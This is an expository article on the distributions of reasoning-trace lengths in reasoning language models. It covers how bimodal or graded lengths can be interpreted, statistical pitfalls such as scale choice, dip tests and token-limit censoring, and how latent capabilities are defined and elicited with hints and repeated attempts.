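# Reasoning-length distributions and latent capability in reasoning models

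## Reasoning length and the places where a capability can be latent

A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out its working before it gives a final answer. It may write a few dozen words for one question and many thousands for another, and the length can also differ widely between two attempts at the same question. Anyone who can see the working can measure its length, and the distribution of lengths may carry information about how the model solves problems. A short group and a long group might mean that the model has two ways of solving them, while a continuous spread might mean that it has only one. When a model gets a problem wrong, it may lack the ability to solve it, or it may have the ability but not reach it, in which case researchers call the ability a latent capability.

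### Tokens and traces

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, a model passes all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, and the top layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the pick is random, two attempts at the same problem can diverge at an early token and end with different lengths and answers.

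Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further for use. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of model that the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same base. The Think version is a reasoning model, which writes a reasoning trace before its final answer. The number of tokens in that trace is the reasoning length. The Instruct version is an instruct model, tuned to follow instructions and give shorter, more direct answers without writing a reasoning trace first. Its training still included some long reasoning, because the developers had put some reasoning traces into the data for the shared base.

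An instruct model may still write a few lines of working. According to Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, the difference is that an instruct model tends to follow one approach to its end, while a reasoning model tries several, backs up and checks.

In a transformer, the layered design behind most current language models, the reasoning trace is at least partly the thinking itself, rather than a transcript of thinking that happened elsewhere. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains why. Within one run of the stack, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A high layer's result can return to a low layer only if the model writes a token, which the next run reads in at the bottom. The layers therefore limit how many sequential steps the model can perform before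 it writes a token.

The cap applies only to serial steps. A transformer also does a lot of work in parallel, which is enough for many tasks. Repeated squaring is different because nobody knows a general way to start the tenth squaring before the ninth is done. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show that the number of layers bounds the serial steps without a trace, while $T$ intermediate tokens raise the possible number to $T$. The gain also depends on how fast $T$ grows with the size of the problem. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show that a trace growing only with the logarithm of the input length adds little, while one growing in proportion to the input length adds a clear new ability (under standard assumptions in complexity theory).

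These theorems describe what some transformer, with suitable weights, could compute. They don't establish that a particular trained model uses its tokens this way, since a model can also fill a trace with repetition. A long trace allows many serial steps but doesn't prove that the problem needed them. The cap also depends on the model's design. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that models which pass hidden states forward, as well as tokens, could do far more unwritten serial work.

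### Three distributions from the same attempts

"The distribution of reasoning lengths" can mean at least three things, which people easily confuse. The table gives invented lengths, in tokens, for four attempts at each of three problems.

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 200 | 220 | 240 | 260 | 230 |
| Problem B | 300 | 3,100 | 340 | 2,900 | 1,660 |
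| Problem C | 2,800 | 3,000 | 3,200 | 3,400 | 3,100 |

Each row is a within-problem distribution, which consists of the lengths of a model's many attempts at one problem. The last column is the across-problem distribution, which has one number per problem, either the average or the median length. Combining all twelve lengths, regardless of problem, gives the pooled distribution.

The pooled lengths here are bimodal, meaning that they have two separate peaks. Six attempts are between 200 and 340 tokens long, six are between 2,800 and 3,400, and none fall in between. The averages are graded, meaning that they spread over a range without separate groups. They are 230, 1,660 and 3,100 tokens, almost evenly spaced. So the same twelve attempts support "two groups" or "a continuous range", depending on which distribution someone plots. The difference comes from Problem B, which has an average of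 1,660 tokens although no attempt at it came near that length. Twelve attempts are also far too few for a statistical test of two peaks.

### Two readings of the lengths

On one reading, two peaks in the distribution of reasoning lengths mean two kinds of problem. The model solves some problems directly, giving a correct answer with little or no written reasoning. Others need deliberation, meaning that the model would not reliably reach the correct answer without written reasoning. This reading borrows from psychology, where "System 1" is quick judgement and "System 2" is slow, deliberate thought. Marjanović and colleagues note that people often portray ordinary language models as System 1 thinkers, and it is easy to extend that idea to a reasoning model that switches between the two systems. If this is right, the gap between the peaks reflects a real division, and each problem belongs to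 one kind or the other.

The alternative explanation is that difficulty varies continuously, with no boundary, and reasoning length increases with difficulty. Any clusters in length would then come from the choice of problems. For example, a test set that mixes school arithmetic with olympiad questions would produce two peaks because it combines two groups of problems with very different difficulty.

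Stopping the model early and forcing an answer could also distinguish the two readings. If there are two kinds of problem, accuracy should barely fall on the direct ones and fall a lot on the deliberative ones. If difficulty is continuous, the loss of accuracy should grow gradually from the easiest problems to the hardest.

Problem B is hard to explain on the first reading, because a problem that draws both short and long traces does not obviously belong to one kind. One could reply that the switch belongs to the attempt rather than the problem, but that is a different and weaker claim. The second reading needs a measure of difficulty that is independent of length, or "length follows difficulty" is true by definition. Length might also follow something other than difficulty. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) includes the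 suggestion that length tracks how close a problem is to the training data, which would make a long trace a sign of unfamiliarity.

### What makes a capability latent

A latent capability is an ability that a model does not show by default but shows after a change that does not itself supply it. The last condition is needed to exclude changes such as telling the model the answer, which leads it to answer correctly but does not uncover an ability.

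One way to make the clause more precise is to restrict the kinds of change. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, count a capability as present when average performance stays well above a baseline and survives small rewordings of the question and the prompt. They call it latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activations as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. This definition is workable, but treating every capability that requires training as absent looks too strict. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, argue that further training sometimes teaches a capability and sometimes only elicits one that was already there. They add that a model with the latent capability and a model without it can score exactly the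 same before the training.

Another way is to measure how much information the change contains. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task, given a model, as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches score $\delta$ on task $T$ when it can use the model's weights $\theta$. If the task needs a very long program without the model and a very short one with it, most of the ability must sit in the weights, because the short program has no room for it.

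Counting bits works for a task, meaning a whole range of questions. It fails for a single problem, because the answer may be only a dozen characters long, and a hint can easily be longer than the answer and still reveal less. For hints on one problem, someone has to examine the hint's content.

### One equation, four cases

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, print part of a model's attempt at this problem: for $a > 1$, find the sum of the real solutions of

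$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x.$$

The answer is $\frac{\sqrt{4a-3}-1}{2}$. A patient solver can square twice to get $x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + a^2 - a = 0$, factor the left side as $(x^2 + x + 1 - a)(x^2 - x - a)$, and discard the roots that squaring introduced, which leaves one. A neater way is to call the inner square root $y$, so that $x^2 = a - y$ and $y^2 = a + x$. Subtracting gives $y^2 - x^2 = x + y$, and dividing by $x + y$, which is positive, gives $y = x + 1$. Substituting this into $x^2 = a - y$ gives a quadratic in $x$. A solver can easily go wrong by adding all four roots of the quartic, which gives 0, or both roots of the correct factor, which gives −1.

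In the first case, the model gives the correct formula immediately, with no written working, so the ability is not latent. An observer still cannot tell whether the model did the algebra in its layers or remembered a published solution.

A model may answer 0 when it has to reply immediately, but get the formula right after a page of algebra, or in a few attempts out of many. This is the clearest kind of latent capability, because room to write and extra attempts give the model no information about the equation. The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1 - (1-p)^k$, and the score for a test set is the average over its problems. A model that solves the equation 2% of the time has a pass@100 of about 87%.

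That figure does not mean that the model could pick out its own correct attempt. Guessing can also inflate it. Random answers to a four-option multiple-choice question give a pass@16 of 99%, though a formula in $a$ is much harder to guess.

A third model squares twice, reaches the quartic and gets stuck there on every one of several hundred attempts. When someone adds the line "call the inner root $y$ and subtract the two equations" to the prompt, the model finishes correctly. The added line is a hint, which is partial information about a solution given along with the problem. It supplied the substitution the model had failed to find, while the ability to carry that substitution through was latent in the model. So whether this model "could solve the problem" depends on whether the question is about finding the substitution or carrying it through.

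How strongly a correct answer suggests latent capability also depends on the hint. "Try squaring both sides" gives away almost nothing. If the hint is "show that $y = x + 1$", little remains beyond solving a quadratic, so success is poor evidence of latent capability. Experimenters therefore vary the hint level, which is the amount of help given, often measured as the fraction of a correct solution revealed. Some look for the minimum effective hint, the smallest tested amount of a reasoning trace after which another model answers correctly.

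The last model cannot answer even when given the idea. In attempt after attempt, it names the inner root as told and subtracts, but then either loses a sign or keeps both roots and answers −1. It therefore lacks more than the insight. It is harder to say whether the ability is absent altogether, since a fuller hint or a little training might still bring it out.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) has a similar scheme for facts. It separates facts that a model recalls directly, facts it recalls only with thinking, facts it has stored but cannot recall even with thinking, and facts it has not stored. A fifth group covers facts that a model seems to work out without having stored them. To test for storage, the researchers give the model a hint, which is the source text leading up to a fact, cut off just before the answer. In mathematics, by contrast, a useful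 hint is normally a piece of the solution.

### Where rare success ends

Whether a model appears to succeed rarely or to need the idea depends partly on how many attempts it gets. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call a problem feasible if at least one attempt in eight succeeds, and out of reach if the success rate is below about 2.3%, roughly the highest rate still plausible after 128 straight failures. A problem with a true success rate of 1% would count as out of reach, but a model would still have about a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

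The line matters for training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, has a model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, and rewards only correct answers. Training then makes attempts like the rewarded ones more probable, so if every attempt fails, there is no correct attempt to reinforce. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 attempts per question, and at a 2% success rate about 72% of such groups would contain no success.

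People disagree about whether this training creates abilities or uncovers them, partly because they define "capability" differently. In a toy example from Wang and colleagues, a solution takes five independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds in about 0.24% of attempts. If the success rate for each step rises to 70%, the chain succeeds in about 17%. Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because they define capability by whether sampling finds a solution. Someone looking at the individual steps would say the model could already do each of them. Under the definition of latent capability above, the second description seems more accurate, though "could already do" is generous for a step that fails 70% of the time.

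Reasoning length reveals only some of these differences. A short correct trace suggests a direct solution, and a long correct one is compatible with deliberation. Length is less informative when the model fails. A model that lacks one idea and a model that could not use the idea even if given it may both write thousands of tokens before giving a wrong answer or reaching the token limit, where the software stops generation. Their token counts can be the same, so a hint is needed to tell them apart.

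## What the shape of a length distribution can and cannot show

Psychologists often take two peaks in a set of measurements as a sign of two mental processes. *Good things peak in pairs* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2013) describes this practice and notes that there is no agreed standard measure of bimodality. With reasoning lengths, one mechanism can produce two peaks, and a single peak doesn't rule out two mechanisms.

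### When two groups make one peak

Suppose a model has two ways of solving problems, and each gives a normal distribution of lengths with standard deviation $\sigma$. If half the attempts come from each, the combined curve has one peak whenever the two means are at most $2\sigma$ apart. By symmetry, the combined curve is level at the midpoint between the means. A normal curve bends downward within one $\sigma$ of its mean and upward further out. So if the means are less than $2\sigma$ apart, both curves bend downward at the midpoint and it is the top of a single peak, but if they are further apart, both bend upward there and it is the bottom of a dip.

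Lengths can't be negative and a few run very long, so a normal curve often fits their logarithms better than the lengths themselves. If one group of responses has a median of 500 tokens and another has a median of 4,000, the means of their natural logarithms differ by $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. With a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.5$ on that scale in each group, about two thirds of the short group falls between 300 and 820 tokens, the means are more than $4\sigma$ apart, and the combined distribution of log lengths has two clear peaks. With $\sigma = 1.1$, about two thirds of the short group falls between 170 and 1,500 tokens, the means are only $1.9\sigma$ apart, and there is one peak, even though the model still has two ways of solving problems and is only less consistent in how much it writes.

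Two groups are harder to see in a distribution when their sizes are unequal. Ray and Lindsay show in *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* that even when the means are more than $2\sigma$ apart, two peaks appear only if each group's share falls within a certain range. For means $3\sigma$ apart, *Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023) puts the lower end of that range at about 20%. The length distribution of a model that deliberated on one problem in ten could therefore have a long tail and no second peak.

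### Peaks depend on the scale

Whether a plot has two peaks also depends on its horizontal axis. If $g$ is the density of the log lengths, the density of the raw lengths is

$$f(x) = \frac{g(\ln x)}{x}.$$

The division by $x$ is needed because equal distances on a log axis cover equal ratios. On that axis, the range from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens is as wide as the range from 500 to 1,000 but contains eight times as many possible lengths. Converting to the raw scale therefore spreads the long attempts over more values and can remove their peak. The table uses the same two medians, 500 and 4,000 tokens, with groups of equal size.

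| $\sigma$ of log lengths | Distance between means | Peaks on log scale | Peaks on raw scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4.2\sigma$ | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | $3.0\sigma$ | 2 | 1 |
| 1.1 | $1.9\sigma$ | 1 | 1 |

A log scale can also merge two peaks into one. Two equally sized groups whose raw lengths are normally distributed, with means of 3,000 and 5,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 800, produce two peaks on the raw scale but only one on the log scale. Medians are safer because half the attempts lie below the median on either scale. Neither scale is the correct one, so a claim of two peaks is incomplete without the scale, and it's worth checking whether both peaks also appear on the other.

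### What the statistical tests test

A histogram of a few hundred lengths has bumps by chance, so researchers need a test. The usual choice is Hartigan's dip test. *critband* (2026), which describes a software package for finding peaks, gives its statistic as

$$D = \inf_{F \in \mathcal{U}} \sup_x |F_n(x) - F(x)|.$$

Here $F_n(x)$ is the share of observed lengths at or below $x$, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of cumulative curves of all single-peaked distributions. Such a curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip $D$ is the largest vertical gap between $F_n$ and the closest curve in $\mathcal{U}$. To judge whether $D$ is large, the analyst draws many samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, the least peaked of the single-peaked distributions, and counts how often their dips are at least as large as $D$.

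A significant result indicates more than one peak, but it doesn't show how many there are or which group an attempt belongs to. Because the set $\mathcal{U}$ changes with the axis, the same lengths can give a significant dip on one scale and not on the other. A null result is only weak evidence for a single peak, because the test can miss a second peak when the groups are close together. A mixture of two equal normal groups has two peaks once their means are more than $2\sigma$ apart, but in simulations for *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions*, with about 31,000 points, the test became reliably significant only at about $2.4\sigma$ to $2.5\sigma$.

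Pooling lengths also makes the p-value too small. The test treats every length as an independent draw, but the sixteen attempts at each problem tend to have similar lengths, so 8,000 attempts at 500 problems hold much less information than single attempts at 8,000 problems would.

To fit a mixture model, the analyst assumes that the data come from some number of normal groups, estimates the mean, spread and share of each, and compares fits with one group, two groups and so on, penalising the extra parameters. This can recover groups too close together to form separate peaks, but only if the assumption about their shape is right. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), a biology paper that looks for two types of animal in data on ornament size, warns that a single skewed population will generally get a better score with two or more normal groups than with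 one. Raw reasoning lengths are skewed, and taking logs may not remove the skew.

### One search, many lengths

Suppose a model works on a problem by trying ideas until it hits on the key step, and every token has the same small chance $p$ of being where that happens. The probability that it is still searching after $t$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^t \approx e^{-pt},$$

and the average search takes $1/p$ tokens. Let that average be 50,000, and ignore the tokens needed to write up the answer. One attempt in ten will finish within about 5,300 tokens, and another one in ten will need more than 115,000. That is a 22-fold difference between attempts at the same problem, by the same method. The long attempts were only unlucky.

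Now impose a token limit of 32,000. The share of attempts still searching at that point is $e^{-32{,}000/50{,}000} = e^{-0.64}$, or about 53%. In a histogram with bars 1,000 tokens wide, the first bar holds 2% of attempts, the bars shrink gradually to about 1%, and then the bar at the limit holds 53%. It looks like a short group that the model solves and a long group that it can't. The second peak is false. (On a log axis the first peak disappears instead, because the finished attempts become denser all the way up to the limit.)

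Under this model, attempts that fail at the limit do so because they run out of tokens, not because the ability is missing. Doubling the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens raises the share of solved attempts from 47% to 72%. The search is also memoryless, so an attempt that has found nothing after 32,000 tokens still needs 50,000 more on average, the same as a new attempt. At least one of four separate 32,000-token attempts therefore succeeds about 92% of the time, the same rate as a single attempt of 128,000 tokens.

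Discarding unfinished attempts makes the underestimate of average length worse. When the true average is 50,000 tokens and attempts are cut off at 32,000, counting each unfinished attempt as 32,000 tokens gives an average of about 23,600, while averaging only the finished attempts gives about 14,300. If the chance of finishing is the same at every token, the right estimate is the total number of tokens in all attempts, finished or not, divided by the number of attempts that finished.

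Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, handle the problem more generally with methods from survival analysis, which medical statisticians use when a study ends before every patient has had the outcome. They treat an attempt at the limit as right-censored, meaning that its full length is unknown but at least that long. Correct and incorrect endings are competing events, each with its own hazard:

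$$h_k(t) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{\Pr(t \le T < t+\varepsilon,\; J=k \mid T \ge t)}{\varepsilon}.$$

$T$ is the full length, $J$ records whether the answer is right or wrong, and $h_k(t)$ is the rate at which attempts still running at $t$ end in outcome $k$.

One of their examples asks for the least odd prime factor of $2019^8+1$, which is 97. In one attempt, Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, found the answer after 1,478 tokens. In another, the model tested 97 but miscalculated a remainder as 13 instead of 33, so it rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. In a third, it was still testing small primes when it hit the 4,096-token limit. It is unknown whether the model would have found 97 with more tokens, and simply marking the attempt wrong hides this uncertainty.

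Comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers to the same problem is also a way to check the constant-chance model. If right and wrong endings both have constant hazards, the two sets of lengths should have the same distribution. If wrong answers are consistently longer, the constant-chance model needs changing. The comparison has to be made within one problem because, when problems differ in difficulty, the easy ones finish first and the pooled hazard falls even if the hazard for each problem is constant. Someone looking only at the pooled data might conclude that the reasoning model gets stuck.

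A tight token limit can make a model fail on problems that are easy for it. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. When reasoning and answer together were limited to 256 tokens, 98.6% of the responses reached the limit. At 512 tokens, 37.4% finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. For the rest, a program extracted answers from the unfinished text, and accuracy was 31.8%. With thinking mode off and the same 512-token limit, the model answered 93.1% of all the questions correctly. So most of the responses that reached the limit were to problems the model could solve.

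### Switches between attempts and within them

A model can also produce two real groups of lengths from problems that vary continuously. Suppose problem difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the model answers in about 100 tokens when difficulty is below 4. From 4 upward, it runs a full reasoning routine, which uses 1,500 tokens to restate the problem and check the answer, plus 400 tokens per point of difficulty. A problem at 3.9 gets about 100 tokens, and a nearly identical one at 4.1 gets 3,140. Overall, 40% of problems get about 100 tokens, 60% get between 3,100 and 5,500, and none fall in between. Some products deliberately build in such a switch by offering separate quick and thinking modes.

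This would explain why Problem B in the earlier table produced both short and long traces. If the model's judgement of difficulty is noisy, it will place a problem near the threshold above it in some attempts and below it in others. Unlike the two-kinds reading, this explanation predicts that problems with mixed lengths should cluster at middling difficulty.

A switch inside an attempt may leave no mark on the shape at all. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, model a response as a process with two states. In the reasoning state the model explores, its next token is very uncertain, and it can't stop. In the "verbatim" state it writes out what it has settled on, and every token has a constant chance $h$ of ending the response. The model leaves the reasoning state with a constant chance $q$ per token, so each spell of exploring lasts $1/q$ tokens on average, and it may return for another.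 From this renewal argument (the name for reasoning about repeated, independent spells) they derive

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = a + b\,\mathbb{E}[T_R],$$

where $L$ is the length of the response and $T_R$ the number of tokens in the reasoning state.

The linear relation follows almost directly from how the process is defined. If every verbatim token ends the response with probability $h$, the response contains $1/h$ verbatim tokens on average, however often the model returns to reasoning, so the expected length is $1/h$ plus the expected number of reasoning tokens. When such a process starts in the reasoning state, the distribution of raw lengths has a single peak, even though the model has two states.

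As evidence, Chen and colleagues show that the number of high-entropy tokens rose with response length and accuracy during training. (Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.) This evidence is weak because the count would tend to grow with length anyway. They count a token only if its entropy is in the top 5% of its batch and it is on a list of words that signal reasoning, such as "however", and a batch of longer responses has more tokens in its top 5%. They also list a better test, which is whether the chance of stopping falls as entropy rises.

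### How much length a problem needs

None of this explains why some problems need more tokens than others. There are several proposed explanations, but they differ in whether they define the needed length as the length with the highest accuracy, the length an efficient model would write, or the shortest length that is enough to solve the problem.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, argue that accuracy first rises with length and then falls. Their model of the process is a sum with $T$ additions, which a language model splits into $N$ steps. At each step it can go wrong in choosing what to calculate, with probability $T/C$, or in calculating it, with probability $T/(NM)$. $C$ is the hardest task the training covered, and $M$ is the model's capability, roughly how many additions it can manage in one step. Every step has to succeed, so accuracy is

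$$A(N) = \alpha\left[\left(1-\frac{T}{C}\right)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N,$$

with $\alpha$ a constant. Put $\alpha = 1$, $T = M$ and a 1% chance of choosing the wrong calculation. Two steps give an accuracy of 25%, eight give 32%, and fifty give 22%. With few steps each one is too hard, and with many the small errors add up. The best $N$ grows with the difficulty of the task and shrinks with the capability of the model.

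To test this, Wu and colleagues used the Qwen2.5 instruct models to sample 60 solutions of varied length for each of a set of hard competition problems. Accuracy peaked at 14 steps for the smallest model and 4 for the largest. For the smallest, the best number of steps correlated at 0.57 with difficulty, which they measured by how often the same model failed. They also trained small GPT-2 models on sums where they could set the number of steps. For sums of 24 additions, five steps gave 96% accuracy and 24 steps gave 68%.

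The controlled experiment is convincing for sums, but it is less clear that the falling half of the curve applies to reasoning models. Under the formula, any error makes the final answer wrong, whereas a reasoning model often goes back and corrects its errors. Wu and colleagues count checking and backtracking as "steps", which seems hasty, because a step that repairs an earlier error doesn't multiply the risk in the same way.

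*Critical Thinking* (Lee, Rush and Vafa, 2025) defines critical length as the number of tokens at which a model's accuracy on a task peaks. The paper contributes a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on length or on the model's own failures. The continuous reading of reasoning lengths requires such a measure. The paper represents each task as a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads symbols one at a time. A machine that decides whether 00110 contains an even number of ones needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". It makes five moves, and this number of moves is called the run length. A task can be hard because it has a long run or because it has many states.

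Across 11 models, critical length had an average correlation of 0.80 with run length and only 0.23 with the number of states. This fits the theorems on serial steps, since doing more steps in sequence takes more tokens, while tracking more possibilities at each step takes few extra. The correlation with the number of states varied widely between models, from −0.88 to 0.84, so its weak effect holds only on average.

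Lee, Rush and Vafa gave no instructions about length and relied on natural variation between responses, so their results leave the direction of causation open. An overlong response may be wrong because the model wrote too much, or the model may have written so much because it was already failing to solve the problem. A peak in accuracy would appear either way, but it is still useful for prediction. In an earlier version of the paper, they predicted critical length from run length and number of states, and kept only answers whose length was close to the prediction. This raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 from 94.3% to 97.0% but did not improve that of Llama 3.1 8B.

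In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the question is how an ideal model would spend its tokens. Complexity $\kappa(x)$ is the number of elementary steps in the shortest valid solution to question $x$. The compute law says that the expected reasoning length grows in proportion to it, and the accuracy law says that accuracy decays exponentially:

$$C(x) \approx \alpha\,\kappa(x), \qquad A(x) = e^{-\lambda\kappa(x)}.$$

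The second follows if every step succeeds independently with the same probability. Since nobody can compute $\kappa$ for most questions, Zhang and colleagues test two consequences of the compute law. Length should never fall as complexity rises, and the length for two unrelated questions asked together should equal the sum of their separate lengths.

The first consequence mostly holds. They wrote 30 versions of each of 40 questions, with version 30 repeating an operation 30 times. Across versions, the rank correlation between average length and number of repetitions was above 0.96 for nearly all of the 11 models they tested. The additive prediction fails. When they joined 250 pairs of questions from different branches of mathematics, the length for the pair differed from the sum of the separate lengths by 32% to 53% on average, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 used more tokens on a squaring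 question (1,197) than on a longer question that contained it (817). Average length can therefore put versions of one task in the right order, but it doesn't show how many times more steps one version takes than another. A gap in tokens between two peaks may not correspond to any gap in difficulty.

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, propose that each question has a minimum reasoning length for a given model, rather than an optimal one. They call this minimum the token complexity $\tau$, and assume that the model answers correctly if and only if it writes at least $\tau$ tokens, whatever the style. To estimate $\tau$, they gave a model each question with 31 different prompts, such as "be concise", "only use numbers or equations" or a word limit, and chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. On one competition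 problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right when it wrote more than about 53 tokens and wrong when it wrote fewer, with two exceptions. Over three sets of mathematics questions, the thresholds correctly classified between 90% and 97% of answers as right or wrong.

Those percentages somewhat overstate the support for the theory, because the thresholds were scored on the same answers that were used to set them. If a model gets a question right under 28 of the 31 prompts, a threshold of zero already scores 90%. The theory also appears to contradict the inverted U, since it doesn't allow for an answer being too long, but the two may be compatible. Most of the prompts shorten the answer, and on one of the question sets even "think step-by-step" drew an average of only 586 tokens from GPT-4o, so the data barely reach the lengths that might do harm. All the models were instruct models, and long reasoning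 traces could behave differently.

For the same model and questions, Lee, Che and Peng estimate that an average of 121 tokens would have been enough to reach the best possible accuracy. The rank correlation between the number of tokens GPT-4o wrote and the number each question needed was at most 0.57 under any prompt they list. Written length is therefore a poor measure of needed length. If there are two kinds of problem, it is better to look for them in the distribution of needed length, $\tau$, where problems with direct solutions should cluster near zero with a gap above them.

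## Reasoning lengths measured in open models

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) make the most explicit published claim that reasoning lengths have two peaks, in half a sentence in an appendix to *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* They tested 53 models on 14 basic tasks, such as sorting a list or finding a median, with 1,000 newly generated problems per task for the open models. They write that lengths are roughly log-normal in standard models, while reasoning models show a "bimodal distribution with peaks at constraint boundaries". This seems to describe a pooled distribution, but they don't say which models or runs they combined, and they give no histogram, counts or statistical test for it.

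They do report average lengths with and without a limit of 1,024 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, an open reasoning model from Microsoft, averaged 6,781 tokens without the limit and 1,022 with it. Since 1,022 is two tokens below the maximum, nearly every response must have reached the limit or come very close, which produces the kind of false peak described earlier. The Qwen3 results are harder to interpret. Qwen3-8B averaged 791 tokens under the limit, which could reflect either a clear gap in lengths below the limit or a smooth spread up to it. If the responses that finished averaged 500 tokens, about 44% of them finished, and if they averaged 700, about 72% did.

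The plural "boundaries" may mean that one distribution includes both the limited runs and the unlimited ones, which end at each model's own maximum. Unfinished responses would then cluster in two places. The token limit is enough to explain a peak at a boundary, but nobody can check whether it explains both peaks without the individual lengths.

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have learned fixed response templates and don't adapt to the problem. Their own examples fit this poorly because the lengths vary so much. Phi-4-reasoning used 312 tokens to sort a list, 1,456 for a division and 4,837 to add eight numbers. However, these lengths don't seem to follow the difficulty of the problems.

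### One token or three hundred

GPT-4o, a closed instruct model, shows a much cleaner gap in response length. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) wrote problems that define a logical operator by its truth table, assign true or false to some variables, and ask for the value of a chain such as ((A OR B) OR C) OR D. Some operators had familiar names and others had invented ones. With five operations in the chain, GPT-4o answered the AND and OR problems in exactly one token, "True" or "False", while every operator with an invented name took at least 335 tokens on average. Each average covers 50 problems, so this is an across-problem comparison in which each data point is an operator rather than a single problem.

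For XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, the paper gives 187 tokens in the text and about 300 in a table caption. The four standard operators averaged 141 tokens, so if XOR averaged 187, IF-THEN must have averaged about 375. XOR's average of 187 could come from a mixture of one-token answers and answers of about 350 tokens. That mixture would give the four operators a combined standard deviation of about 180 tokens, which is consistent with the 181 that Rao and colleagues report. This is only an inference from summary figures, but if it's right, XOR behaves like Problem B in the earlier table.

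Response length also jumps as operations are added. TARN, one of the invented names, stands for NOR, which is true only when both inputs are false. With two operations, GPT-4o averaged 5 tokens on TARN and got 36% right. With three, it averaged 321 tokens and got 98% right. Adding one operation therefore multiplied the length by about sixty, as a threshold switch would. The threshold was also too high. GPT-4o answered all 50 two-operation XOR problems in one token but got only 62% right, when guessing would get about half, so a short answer does not always mean that the model solved the problem directly.

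The gap may reflect the researchers' choice of operators, since a set with more intermediate cases might have filled it. AND and OR may still pose a different kind of problem from the other operators. A chain of ANDs is true only if every variable is true, which a model can check in parallel, while a chain of NORs is much harder to shortcut. The division was less distinct for the reasoning model o3-mini, which on the same problems averaged 227 tokens for the standard operators and 630 for the invented ones, with standard deviations of 176 and 266.

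### Harder problems, longer traces

The evidence for graded lengths comes mostly from averages across problems. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, collected 20 attempts at each of 90 competition mathematics problems from four open reasoning models. The models were Nvidia's LN-Super-49B, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, R1-670B (a later version of DeepSeek-R1), and R1-32B (a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces). For each model, they sorted the problems by how often that model succeeded and split them into thirds. The table gives the average reasoning length in tokens.

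| Model | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 5,700 | 14,600 | 16,600 |
| R1-32B | 5,300 | 13,300 | 15,700 |
| QwQ-32B | 8,400 | 15,600 | 22,300 |
| R1-670B | 13,000 | 15,500 | 28,400 |

Average reasoning length rises with difficulty in all four models, as the continuous reading predicts, but three averages per model can't rule out a distribution with two peaks. Most of the rise comes between the easiest and middle thirds for LN-Super-49B, and between the middle and hardest thirds for R1-670B. A mix of short and long attempts could produce either pattern if the share of long ones grew with difficulty. Hassid and colleagues left out attempts that had not finished within 32,768 tokens, which probably makes the averages for the hardest third too low.

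A plot of individual lengths would be more informative. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) includes one for DeepSeek-R1 on the single task of finding causal relationships in written passages. Most traces were between 2,000 and 7,000 tokens long, and few exceeded 12,000. The lengths form one broad range with a long tail. On the continuous reading, a set of similar problems should produce roughly this shape, but two overlapping groups could also produce it.

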